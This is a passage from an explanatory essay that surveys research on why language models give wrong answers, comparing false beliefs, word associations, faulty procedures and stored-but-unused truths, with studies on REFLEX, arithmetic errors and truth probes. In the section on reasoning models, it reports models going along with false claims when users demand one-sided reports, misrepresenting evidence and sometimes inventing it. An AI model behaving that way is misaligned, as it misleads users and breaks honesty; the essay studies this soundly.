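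Jung and colleagues also had experts rate the explanations that the solver had accepted for 50 wrong answers to another set of questions. In 42% of cases, all the accepted explanations were factual, which left no false proposition for an investigator to remove. However, they found that many of the questions had no clear-cut answer, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable answers that differed from the official one.

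### Belief graphs

In REFLEX (Kassner et al., 2023), the model supplies both the beliefs and most of the rules that connect them. REFLEX turns each answer option into a statement, and the model generates premises that together would imply it. REFLEX then queries the model about each premise ("Do mammals give live birth?") and about the rule itself ("Do these premises imply the statement?"), and records the model's answers and confidence. Jung and colleagues' method did not check the rules this way, so it could rely on an inference that the model would have rejected.

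REFLEX then does the same for the premises, up to five levels deep. It pairs each statement with its negation and adds a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. The options of a multiple-choice question get a similar rule, which strictly requires at least one of them to be true and penalises the choice of more than one. The result is a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules that connect them. Finally, a solver finds the assignment of true and false labels that minimises

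total cost = (confidence in each overruled statement) + (weight of each broken rule).

Kassner and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. The model affirms both when asked about each separately, and it is more confident about the spider. It generates "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" to support the giraffe answer, and "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent" to support the spider answer.

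The following example uses invented numbers to show how the solver might handle this. Suppose the model affirms all of these statements, with confidence 0.9 that spiders give live birth, 0.8 that giraffes do, and only 0.3 that a spider is a rodent. It also affirms, with confidence 0.7, that spiders do *not* give live birth. The other premises and the two rules of inference have weights of 0.95. There is a penalty of 1 for choosing both animals, and the same penalty for accepting a statement together with its negation.

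| What the solver could do | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Reject "spiders give live birth" and break the rule that supports it | 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85 |
| Reject "spiders give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent" | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Reject "spiders do not give live birth" and choose both animals | 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 |
| Reject "giraffes give live birth", the rule that supports it, and "spiders do not give live birth" | 0.8 + 0.95 + 0.7 = 2.45 |

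The option with the lowest penalty is to reject both claims about spiders, which leaves the giraffe as the answer. The solver overrules the model's most confident answer because that answer conflicts with too much else, and it also discards "a spider is a rodent". It discards this claim because the model was unsure of it, not because it is false. If the model's confidence in the claim were 0.95, rejecting both claims would carry a penalty of 1.85, and the solver would instead choose both animals, for a penalty of 1.7. So REFLEX works best on false beliefs that the model holds weakly, but the errors that most need explaining probably rest on beliefs it holds firmly.

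The real weights favour statements over rules. The model's raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues rescale a raw confidence *c* to approximately

exp(*k*(*c* − 1)),

with *k* = 9 for statements and *k* = 36 for generated rules. A raw confidence of 0.9 then gives a statement a weight of about 0.41, but a rule only about 0.03. Unless the model is nearly certain of an inference, the solver can therefore ignore it at almost no cost.

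### More consistent, but hardly more accurate

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX with Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model based on Google's T5, on three collections of multiple-choice questions. EntailmentBank and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and QuaRTz asks how one quantity affects another. The graphs averaged over 350 nodes and 80 constraints per question. Consistency here means how often the system affirms a rule's conclusion when it affirms the rule's premises.

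| Collection (number of questions) | Consistency before and after (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA (500) | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

With REFLEX, consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy barely changed. Wrong answers fell from about 355 to about 350 across all 1,623 questions, ignoring partial credit for choosing several options. Kassner and colleagues claim only that REFLEX doesn't harm accuracy, which these figures support. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on a separate set of EntailmentBank questions, but they had used that set to tune the system's settings.

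If most wrong answers came from contradictions, removing most of the contradictions should have corrected far more than a handful of answers. One explanation is that a contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. The solver has to rely on the model's confidence to choose, and if the model is confidently wrong about as often as it is confidently right, the good and bad corrections will roughly cancel out. The paper contains examples of both. In one good correction, Entailer at first labels false the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle, although it labels true the statements that heating ice melts it and that melting leaves a puddle. The solver uses those two beliefs to reach the right answer.

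Another reason is that many of the contradictions may have had little to do with substantive beliefs. When Kassner and colleagues left out the generated rules of inference, consistency on the tuning questions fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Leaving out the rules that pair statements with their negations reduced it to 90.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from cases where the model had given the same answer for a sentence and its negation. Such cases may reflect difficulty with the word "not", or a tendency to say yes, more than conflicting beliefs about ice or spiders.

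The disappointing accuracy counts against the view that errors come from contradictions, but much less against the view that they come from false beliefs. A model could believe that swallows are fish, have gills and live under water without contradicting itself. Searching for contradictions can expose a false belief only if the model also affirms something that conflicts with it.

Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX answered wrongly. About 30% of these failures involved false beliefs that the solver had not corrected, because the model assigned them high confidence or because there was little evidence against them. In another 30%, the graph lacked an important rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung, because the graph did not include the fact that one lung is enough. Bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions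 with several valid answers each accounted for about 10%. These rough figures from a small sample suggest that false beliefs contribute to a substantial minority of the combined system's errors. Entailer alone might make different errors.

### Consistency in later models

Researchers have since found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in much larger models. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models a set of premises and several related questions, and used a solver to find answers that could not all be true. The model then revised those answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

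Chain-of-thought reasoning alone, without a solver, brought accuracy to 84%. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts brought it to 86%, although only 63% of the question sets were then free of contradictions. In all five models tested this way, voting was one percentage point more accurate than repairing contradictions. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because two tables in the paper give different starting accuracies for DeepSeek-R1. The contradictions also concern premises that the model has just read, so they are closer to reasoning errors than to false beliefs about the world.

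*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty. It proposes ways to make answers more consistent, but none of them reliably makes the answers correct as well.

Another approach is to train the model itself to be consistent. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this with BeliefBank's constraints and reports better factual accuracy than a method with an external solver. But BeliefBank's labels partly come from those constraints, so it is a poor test of whether consistency improves accuracy. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats a model's yes-or-no verdict on an answer as the model's belief, and aims to improve accuracy by making generated answers agree with these verdicts. This seems reasonable if a model judges answers better than it produces them. If its verdicts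 rest on a false belief, however, the training would spread the error to answers that had been right.

Larger models also seem to contradict themselves less when researchers ask for their beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, the beliefs of larger models passed consistency checks more often. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely models follow the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and found that this closeness had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

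Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, compared the probabilities that pretrained models, with no further training, assigned to single words in related sentences. For example, "alcohol" should be a likely continuation of "When driving, it is not safe to drink", and an unlikely one if we delete the "not". The models performed poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusion and agreement between paraphrases, and larger models satisfied some of these constraints less often than smaller ones.

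They also point out that some constraints are easy to satisfy by luck. A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds in three of the four possible combinations of true and false, so random labels satisfy it 75% of the time. Their score therefore measures improvement over chance:

ρ = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀),

where *s* is the probability that the model satisfies the constraint and *s*₀ is the probability that random labels do. For such a rule, an impressive-looking 90% becomes (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.6. REFLEX's measure partly avoids this problem, because it ignores rules whose premises the model denies.

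The two sets of findings may be compatible, since completing a sentence is a different task from answering a question about what is true. If contradictions between stated beliefs become rarer as models improve, the remaining errors will be harder to find by looking for contradictions.

### Self-querying and the original answer

REFLEX's graphs are still useful for studying false beliefs because REFLEX, unlike Forward-Backward Beam Search, queries the model about every generated premise. If Entailer generates "a spider is a rodent" but labels it false when queried, the graph records that label, and the sentence no longer counts as one of the model's beliefs.

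For the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the degree of belief they inferred from many responses. For weak models, it recovered much less.

Repeating a question doesn't necessarily show whether a correct answer will hold up under pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all of 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then tested several models on related facts, and compared the third of answers where the models did best on those facts with the third where they did worst. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the first group and 28.8 points in the second. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large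 Language Models* (2026) likewise measures a belief by how well it persists among the model's other beliefs.

Xu and colleagues' score counts correct answers to the related questions, so it measures how firmly a model holds a true belief. But a similar method should work for a suspected false belief. To test whether a model believes that spiders are rodents, an investigator could ask it whether spiders have fur, gnaw their food and suckle their young.

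Even a thorough set of questions would not show whether the model used the belief in its original answer. Entailer first judges whether spiders give live birth and only afterwards generates premises for that claim. REFLEX does not test whether Entailer's judgement would change if it stopped believing that spiders are rodents, because the solver changes labels in the graph, not the model. Kassner and colleagues call their explanations faithful to the reasoning of the overall system, which does derive its answer from the graph, but they make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

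Querying a model can reveal confident false beliefs that imply a wrong answer, even though the model has not drawn that conclusion from them. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the options are river deltas, mountain glaciers and tropical seas. Entailer strongly believed two false propositions, that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together they imply that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but Entailer correctly denied this and correctly affirmed that glaciers could. The solver then applied the two false beliefs consistently and overruled the correct denial.

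## The view that errors come from associations and faulty procedures

Many wrong answers from language models may come from an association between words, or from a procedure that usually works, rather than from a false proposition. An investigator who looks for a false premise behind such an answer will not find one. Similarly, a calculator whose 3 key sometimes fails will show wrong sums, but nobody would explain them by a false proposition about arithmetic.

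The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects the causes that researchers have proposed. Models inherit human biases from their training text, and training on human ratings can amplify them. The architecture makes models sensitive to the order of information, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, becomes less focused in complex tasks. Training to predict the next token favours completing familiar patterns over working through a problem.

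Biased training text could well give a model false beliefs, but a tendency to give more weight to whatever comes first isn't a proposition, so it can't be true or false. The survey lists causes of error without estimating how many errors each one produces, so the case for this view depends on errors that researchers have examined closely.

### Surnames and birthplaces

A model can learn to give confident, unfounded answers from text that contains no errors. To show this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of half of these people. They also linked surnames to attributes. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute that went with their surname, and otherwise the researchers drew one at random from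 all the possible values. If there are *k* possible birth cities, the chance that a person comes from the city linked to their surname is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*.

With 100 cities, for example, this would be 1% at ρ = 0 and 90.1% at ρ = 0.9.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models where various people were born. Some of these people appeared in the training text, and others were newcomers the researchers made up by changing the middle names of people who did. At ρ = 0, a model has no evidence of a newcomer's birthplace, so it should spread its probability over many cities, and a detector can pick up this uncertainty. At ρ = 0.9, the surname alone makes one city very likely, so the answer looks like a remembered fact. As ρ rose, the models' answers about newcomers increasingly matched the surname rule.

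The detectors included perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own words), the spread of the model's probabilities, and a linear probe of its internal states. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the biographies. In another experiment, they linked the wording of a question to a person's profession. Perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 without this correlation, but its AUROC fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random made-up answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

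Wang and colleagues added examples to teach the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people, but this didn't solve the problem. At higher values of ρ, the models refused fewer of these questions and also answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from models saying "I don't know" about people who were in their training data. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

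Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified setting, every point has a label of +1 or −1, and in certain regions 99% of the points share a label. The best prediction in a region where most labels are +1 is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

They prove that, given enough data, some methods that fit all their training data and still generalise well will also make predictions close to 0.98 for new points in that region. A detector that flags only predictions below some lower threshold will miss them. A method that only memorised would be easy to check, because it would predict zero for any new point, but it would not have learned the pattern. The proof concerns kernel regression, a much simpler method than a language model, and extends to neural networks only through an approximation for very wide ones. It makes the experimental results less surprising, but it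 doesn't establish that every language model must behave this way.

Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models) on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They could not set ρ here, so they measured how often the things named in the question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as the things named in the model's answer. When this overlap was higher, the models gave higher confidence ratings and repeated the same answer more often. For the two smaller open models, most detectors did barely better than chance at picking out errors among the answers with the most overlap.

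In one example, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and only 0.0099 with the Academy. This fits the association explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment because nobody varied the association to see whether the answer changed. Some extra confidence in strongly associated answers is also reasonable, since they are often correct.

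### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a useful test case because researchers can observe some of the procedure that produces the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method, like the column subtraction children learn, or a memorised table of answers. Many individual neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the probability of answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

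One test of this explanation was to silence all the neurons that implemented a given heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. We would expect some accuracy to remain if several heuristics support each answer.

As an example of how this procedure can fail, with invented numbers, suppose that one group of neurons promotes results between 150 and 180 and another promotes results that end in 8. Three numbers fit both patterns: 158, 168 and 178. If the neurons that should single out 158 respond too weakly, the model may write 168 instead. Both rules are correct for this sum, so the model would reach a wrong answer without relying on anything false.

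Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence that real errors arise this way. They compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total. The difference in support was small, so it's probably only part of the explanation.

Larger models also make errors that look like failures of execution. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places sideways. In a close carry error, it carries a one from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column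 that adds up to 10. For example, a model that fails to carry would answer 20 to 11 + 19.

If a model slips with probability *p* at each of these borderline columns, independently of the others, it will avoid such slips in a sum with *n* of them with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors largely fit this pattern. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 borderline columns, so a slip rate of only 2% would make nearly a third of such sums wrong. If the model had believed that a column adding up to 9 carries a one, it should have made an error at almost every such column. Occasional slips at random columns suggest that it usually applies the right rule.

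Misalignment errors seem to have a different cause. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was noticeably more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. It's hard to think of a false belief about addition that would produce this pattern, but difficulty lining up the groups would.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end of the answer were mostly odd when the correct digit was odd, and even when it was even. Wrong digits further left tended to be off by one. We would expect this from a model that combines several partial rules, if its rule for odd and even numbers is more reliable than its rules for the exact digit.

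A model may not use the same procedure for every problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for how accuracy falls as additions get longer. The formula worked for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash, but it worked for Gemini Pro only when the prompt required a fixed digit-by-digit method. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may otherwise use different methods for numbers of different lengths. Asking a model which method it used would not settle the question, since models can describe their own arithmetic incorrectly.

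### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8?

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, often answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. A natural explanation on the belief account is that the model mistakes the digits after the decimal point for whole numbers, and 11 is bigger than 8. Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for inspecting models, analysed the mistake in 2024 and suspected that associated concepts caused it instead. In dates, software versions and Bible verses, 9.11 comes after 9.8, so associations with any of these could push a model towards the wrong answer.

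A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' public letter, describes a similar case. Llama had said that "berry" has no *r*s. Using Transluce's tool, the reader found active groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered that there are two. This is an anecdote, and the reader doesn't say whether suppressing unrelated neurons would have worked as well.

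Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the mistake about 9.11 depends on the layout of the prompt. Llama answered wrongly in all 1,000 trials with "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer, but correctly in all 1,000 trials where the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". However, the model ran at temperature 0, which makes it give nearly the same output every time, so these trials provide much less evidence than independent ones would.

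Sandoval also copied the output of the attention mechanism in one layer from the successful layout into the failing one, which corrected the answer. Copying it in the other direction produced the error. So the model can compare these two numbers correctly, and whether it does depends on something about how it processes the layout. Sandoval further claims that only even-numbered parts of the attention mechanism can repair the error. This needs independent confirmation, since the numbering of those parts is essentially arbitrary.

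The results for other numbers are more relevant to whether Llama has a false belief. If it read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, it should also have answered that 8.12 is bigger than 8.7, that 7.85 is bigger than 7.9 and that 3.25 is bigger than 3.4. It got all three right in both layouts. The only other pair it got wrong was 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair didn't work there. Five pairs is a very small sample, but the results are some evidence against a general false rule about decimals.

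### Errors made while reasoning

The errors discussed so far come from models that answer immediately or almost immediately. When a model writes out its reasoning, false propositions may appear in the text before the answer, so these cases look more promising for the view that false beliefs cause wrong answers.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge, and put each claim to the models in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the neutral version was a question about whether it does, and the strongest was a demand for a comprehensive report confirming it. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with reasoning turned on and off or set to different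 levels. They also used GPT-OSS 20B to judge whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgements matched those of human raters well on a sample of about 400 responses.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. Averaged over the five versions, reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. Whether they challenged a claim depended heavily on how the user put it:

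| Model, with reasoning | False claims rejected when the question was neutral (%) | False claims rejected when the user demanded a report (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium) | 78.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini (medium) | 79.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 58.8 |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often the models already held the false claims. When a user demanded a report, GPT-OSS failed to reject 70.4% of the claims. It rejected 49.2 percentage points more when the question was neutral, so at least 70% of its failures (49.2 out of 70.4) concerned claims that it would otherwise have rejected. The minimum is 43% for GPT-5 Mini and between 55 and 61% for the others. In most of these cases, the model doesn't seem to hold the false claim by the working definition of belief. Some of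 the responses may not be errors of judgement, since a model that writes a one-sided report may simply be doing what the user asked.

The belief account is more plausible for the neutral questions, where the models failed to reject 15 to 21% of the false claims even though nobody pressed them to agree. Some of these failures could reflect false beliefs, though others could be guesses or refusals to take a side.

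Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims, and the reasoning behind those responses. In 57% of cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 82% of those cases, or about 47% of the total, it made small errors while assembling evidence for the claim, then built on them until it reached a confident but false conclusion. In 43% of all cases, the model selected or misrepresented evidence to support the claim. In around 12%, it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

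The small errors are better candidates for spurious beliefs than the claims themselves. They are false, and because they come before the conclusion, the model may have used them to reach it. But Sathyanathan and colleagues don't report asking the models about these propositions in a fresh conversation, so we don't know whether the models believed them beforehand. They may not have, because they often expressed uncertainty and were looking for evidence on one side of the question, which can easily produce falsehoods that they would reject in another context. Showing each error to the model separately, as Zhang and colleagues did with ChatGPT's and GPT-4's false claims, would be an easy way to check.

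### Can an association be a belief?

Defenders of the belief account can reply that an association is often a general belief. If a model keeps placing people called Howell in Camden, we might say it believes Howells come from Camden. No training sentence states this, so it would be an implicit belief of the kind that interests Niwa and colleagues. On this view, the surname experiment shows how spurious beliefs form and why they are hard to detect.

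This reply has some force, because the working definition doesn't require a model to store its beliefs as sentences. But we could redescribe any regular error as a belief. For example, we could say Llama believes that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 whenever "Q:" comes before the question. This only restates the error and gives us no basis for predicting the model's other answers. For the redescription to explain something, the model should affirm the generalisation when asked about it directly and apply it in other tasks.

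Llama's supposed rule about decimals does badly on this test, since the model didn't apply it to 8.12 and 8.7. The random slips in addition do badly too. The surname models do better, because they applied the pattern to people who were not in their training text. But an association between "Howell" and "Camden" would have the same effect, so this result can't decide between the two accounts. Asking a model whether Howells usually come from Camden, or which surnames are common there, would be more informative. An investigator could also mention that a particular woman took the name Howell when she married. If the model believes that families called Howell come from Camden, it should become less confident that she was born there, whereas a simple association between the two words might be unaffected. Wang and colleagues report no such tests.

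Even if a model passed them, the belief might not be false. At ρ = 0.9, people with a given surname usually do come from the city that goes with it, so "Howells usually come from Camden" would be a true belief about the invented population. "All Howells come from Camden" would be false, but a model can answer "Camden" without believing it. There is also no fact about where the newcomers were born, because they don't exist. The model's mistake is presenting a well-informed guess as a memory, which is closer to Kalai and colleagues' account of errors as guesses than to a false premise.

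The question about Sarita Adve is similar. The model correctly believes that computer scientists often have ties to the ACM. It went wrong by relying on this generalisation to answer a question about one person in one year, although Wang and colleagues think it had probably seen the right answer in training. Unlearning the generalisation might correct this answer, but the model would lose a true belief that helps it with other questions.

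## The view that the truth is stored but unused, and the doubt that models have settled beliefs

If the model that gave the wrong academic society for Sarita Adve still had the right answer stored from its training, it made the mistake because it failed to use that answer. Macaw may have made a similar mistake about swallows. Researchers have mostly used probes to find out how often models store a truth but fail to use it.

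### How a truth probe works

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the hidden state for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers therefore usually read the hidden state of the last token, or of one close to it.

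To train a probe, they run many sentences labelled true or false through the model and save a hidden state *h* for each one. A linear probe converts this state into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

*w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *w* · *h* is the sum of their products, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones, while the language model stays the same. To take invented numbers, suppose *h* is (2, −1), the weights are 1 and 0.5, and *b* is −0.5. Then *w* · *h* + *b* = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so *p* is about 0.73. A researcher might conclude that the model treats the sentence as probably true, but critics of probes dispute that inference.

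### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models store more facts than they express. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong.

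They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to text, such as its probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, which is a form of self-querying. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and the answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

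One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores for the candidate answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
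| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing an answer orders three pairs correctly, the probability of calling it true orders five, and the probe orders all eight. Gemma didn't write "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

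By the working definition, Gemma believes both that Volvo makes the B58 and that BMW does, because it would label either answer true. The probe separates the answers better, but it scores "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, and "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". A perfect *K* therefore means only that the right answers scored higher than the wrong ones, not that the model was confident in them.

*K* was higher with the probe than with the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average gap across the three models was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer. A probe that only tracked how readily the model writes an answer would have ranked these correct answers near the bottom, so the probe must have picked up something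 else.

The same experiment also gives a rough idea of how many errors hidden knowledge could explain. When the models wrote the most probable token at each step, they got 21.2% of the questions right. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The last figure is 10.8 points above the first, or about one in seven of the original errors. A better probe might recover more, and these were deliberately obscure facts, but for most of these errors there is no evidence that the model had the truth stored.

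### Earlier evidence of errors despite knowledge

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that information about whether a response is correct is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model answering trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the answer itself had one of 0.85. They then sampled 30 responses to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including those where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. They suggest that a model's tendency to produce likely text may override its tendency to produce true text.

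Orgad and colleagues also sorted the errors by how the 30 responses varied. A false belief is a more natural explanation when a model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time than when it gives ten different answers. They trained further probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88 for questions that the model consistently answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for ones that it consistently answered wrongly. One possible reason is that a firmly held falsehood looks much like a firmly held truth inside the model, but this is a guess, and the probes may have had too few clear examples to learn from.

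Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, looked for unused knowledge without using a probe to establish what a model knew. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all of six attempts, and then asked the same question with a different prompt. The mildest prompt added an instruction to give factual and precise answers and showed the model one worked example instead of three. The harshest put three wrong answers to other questions before the new one. The models then answered between 4% and 24% of these questions wrongly, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but with the mildest prompt it placed it in the Pacific.

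Simhi and colleagues corrected some of these errors by telling the model to give factual and precise answers regardless of any issues in the text. This instruction corrected 9 to 51% of errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, but at most 3.2% on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference is good evidence that the two groups of errors have different causes. However, the instruction is almost the same as the one in the mild prompt that had produced some of the errors, and other wordings worked about as well. The correction may therefore have come mostly from changing the prompt rather than from the request for accuracy.

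These percentages are shares of the questions that the models knew, so they don't tell us what share of all errors happen despite knowledge.

### Using a truth instead of removing a falsehood

With the ordinary prompt, Mistral answered six times out of six that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean, so it seems to have the right belief. But if Niwa and colleagues asked it to explain why the trench is in the Pacific, their search might return "The Java Trench lies in the western Pacific". They would label this a spurious belief and train the model against it. A better remedy would be to help the model use the right belief, for example by changing the prompt or by sampling several answers and choosing among them with a probe.

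Each explanation could also be partly right. Gemma could store both the fact that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and a strong association between "B58" and BMW, and the association could have more influence on its answer. Training it against "BMW makes the Volvo B58" might then correct the answer by weakening the association, even if Gemma had never believed that sentence. So an improvement after unlearning isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

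A probe could help decide between the two accounts. For the question about gills, an investigator could compare the probe's scores for "swallows are fish" and "swallows are birds". A much higher score for the true sentence would support the stored-truth account, and a much higher score for the false one would support the spurious-belief account. If the scores were similar, the model might be guessing. Niwa and colleagues used open models, so they could have run this comparison on the sentences they elicited. The comparison's value depends on whether the probe's scores reflect what the model believes.

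### What a probe may track instead of truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on negated sentences. Probes trained without such sentences judged only 37 to 41% of negated scientific facts correctly.

About half of the negated sentences were true, so this accuracy is worse than chance. We would expect this if the probes often classified a sentence and its negation the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53 to 60%.

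More varied training sentences might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the difficulty is more general. To train a probe, researchers need sentences they can label with confidence. Besides being true, such sentences tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe that detected any of these other properties would do well in testing. Similarly, an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal.

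If a model believes a popular misconception, a probe that tracks what most people believe and a probe that tracks the model's own belief would both score the misconception highly. If the model had instead learned that the misconception is false, the first probe would still score it highly. An investigator who took that probe to measure the model's belief would then wrongly report that the model believes the misconception.

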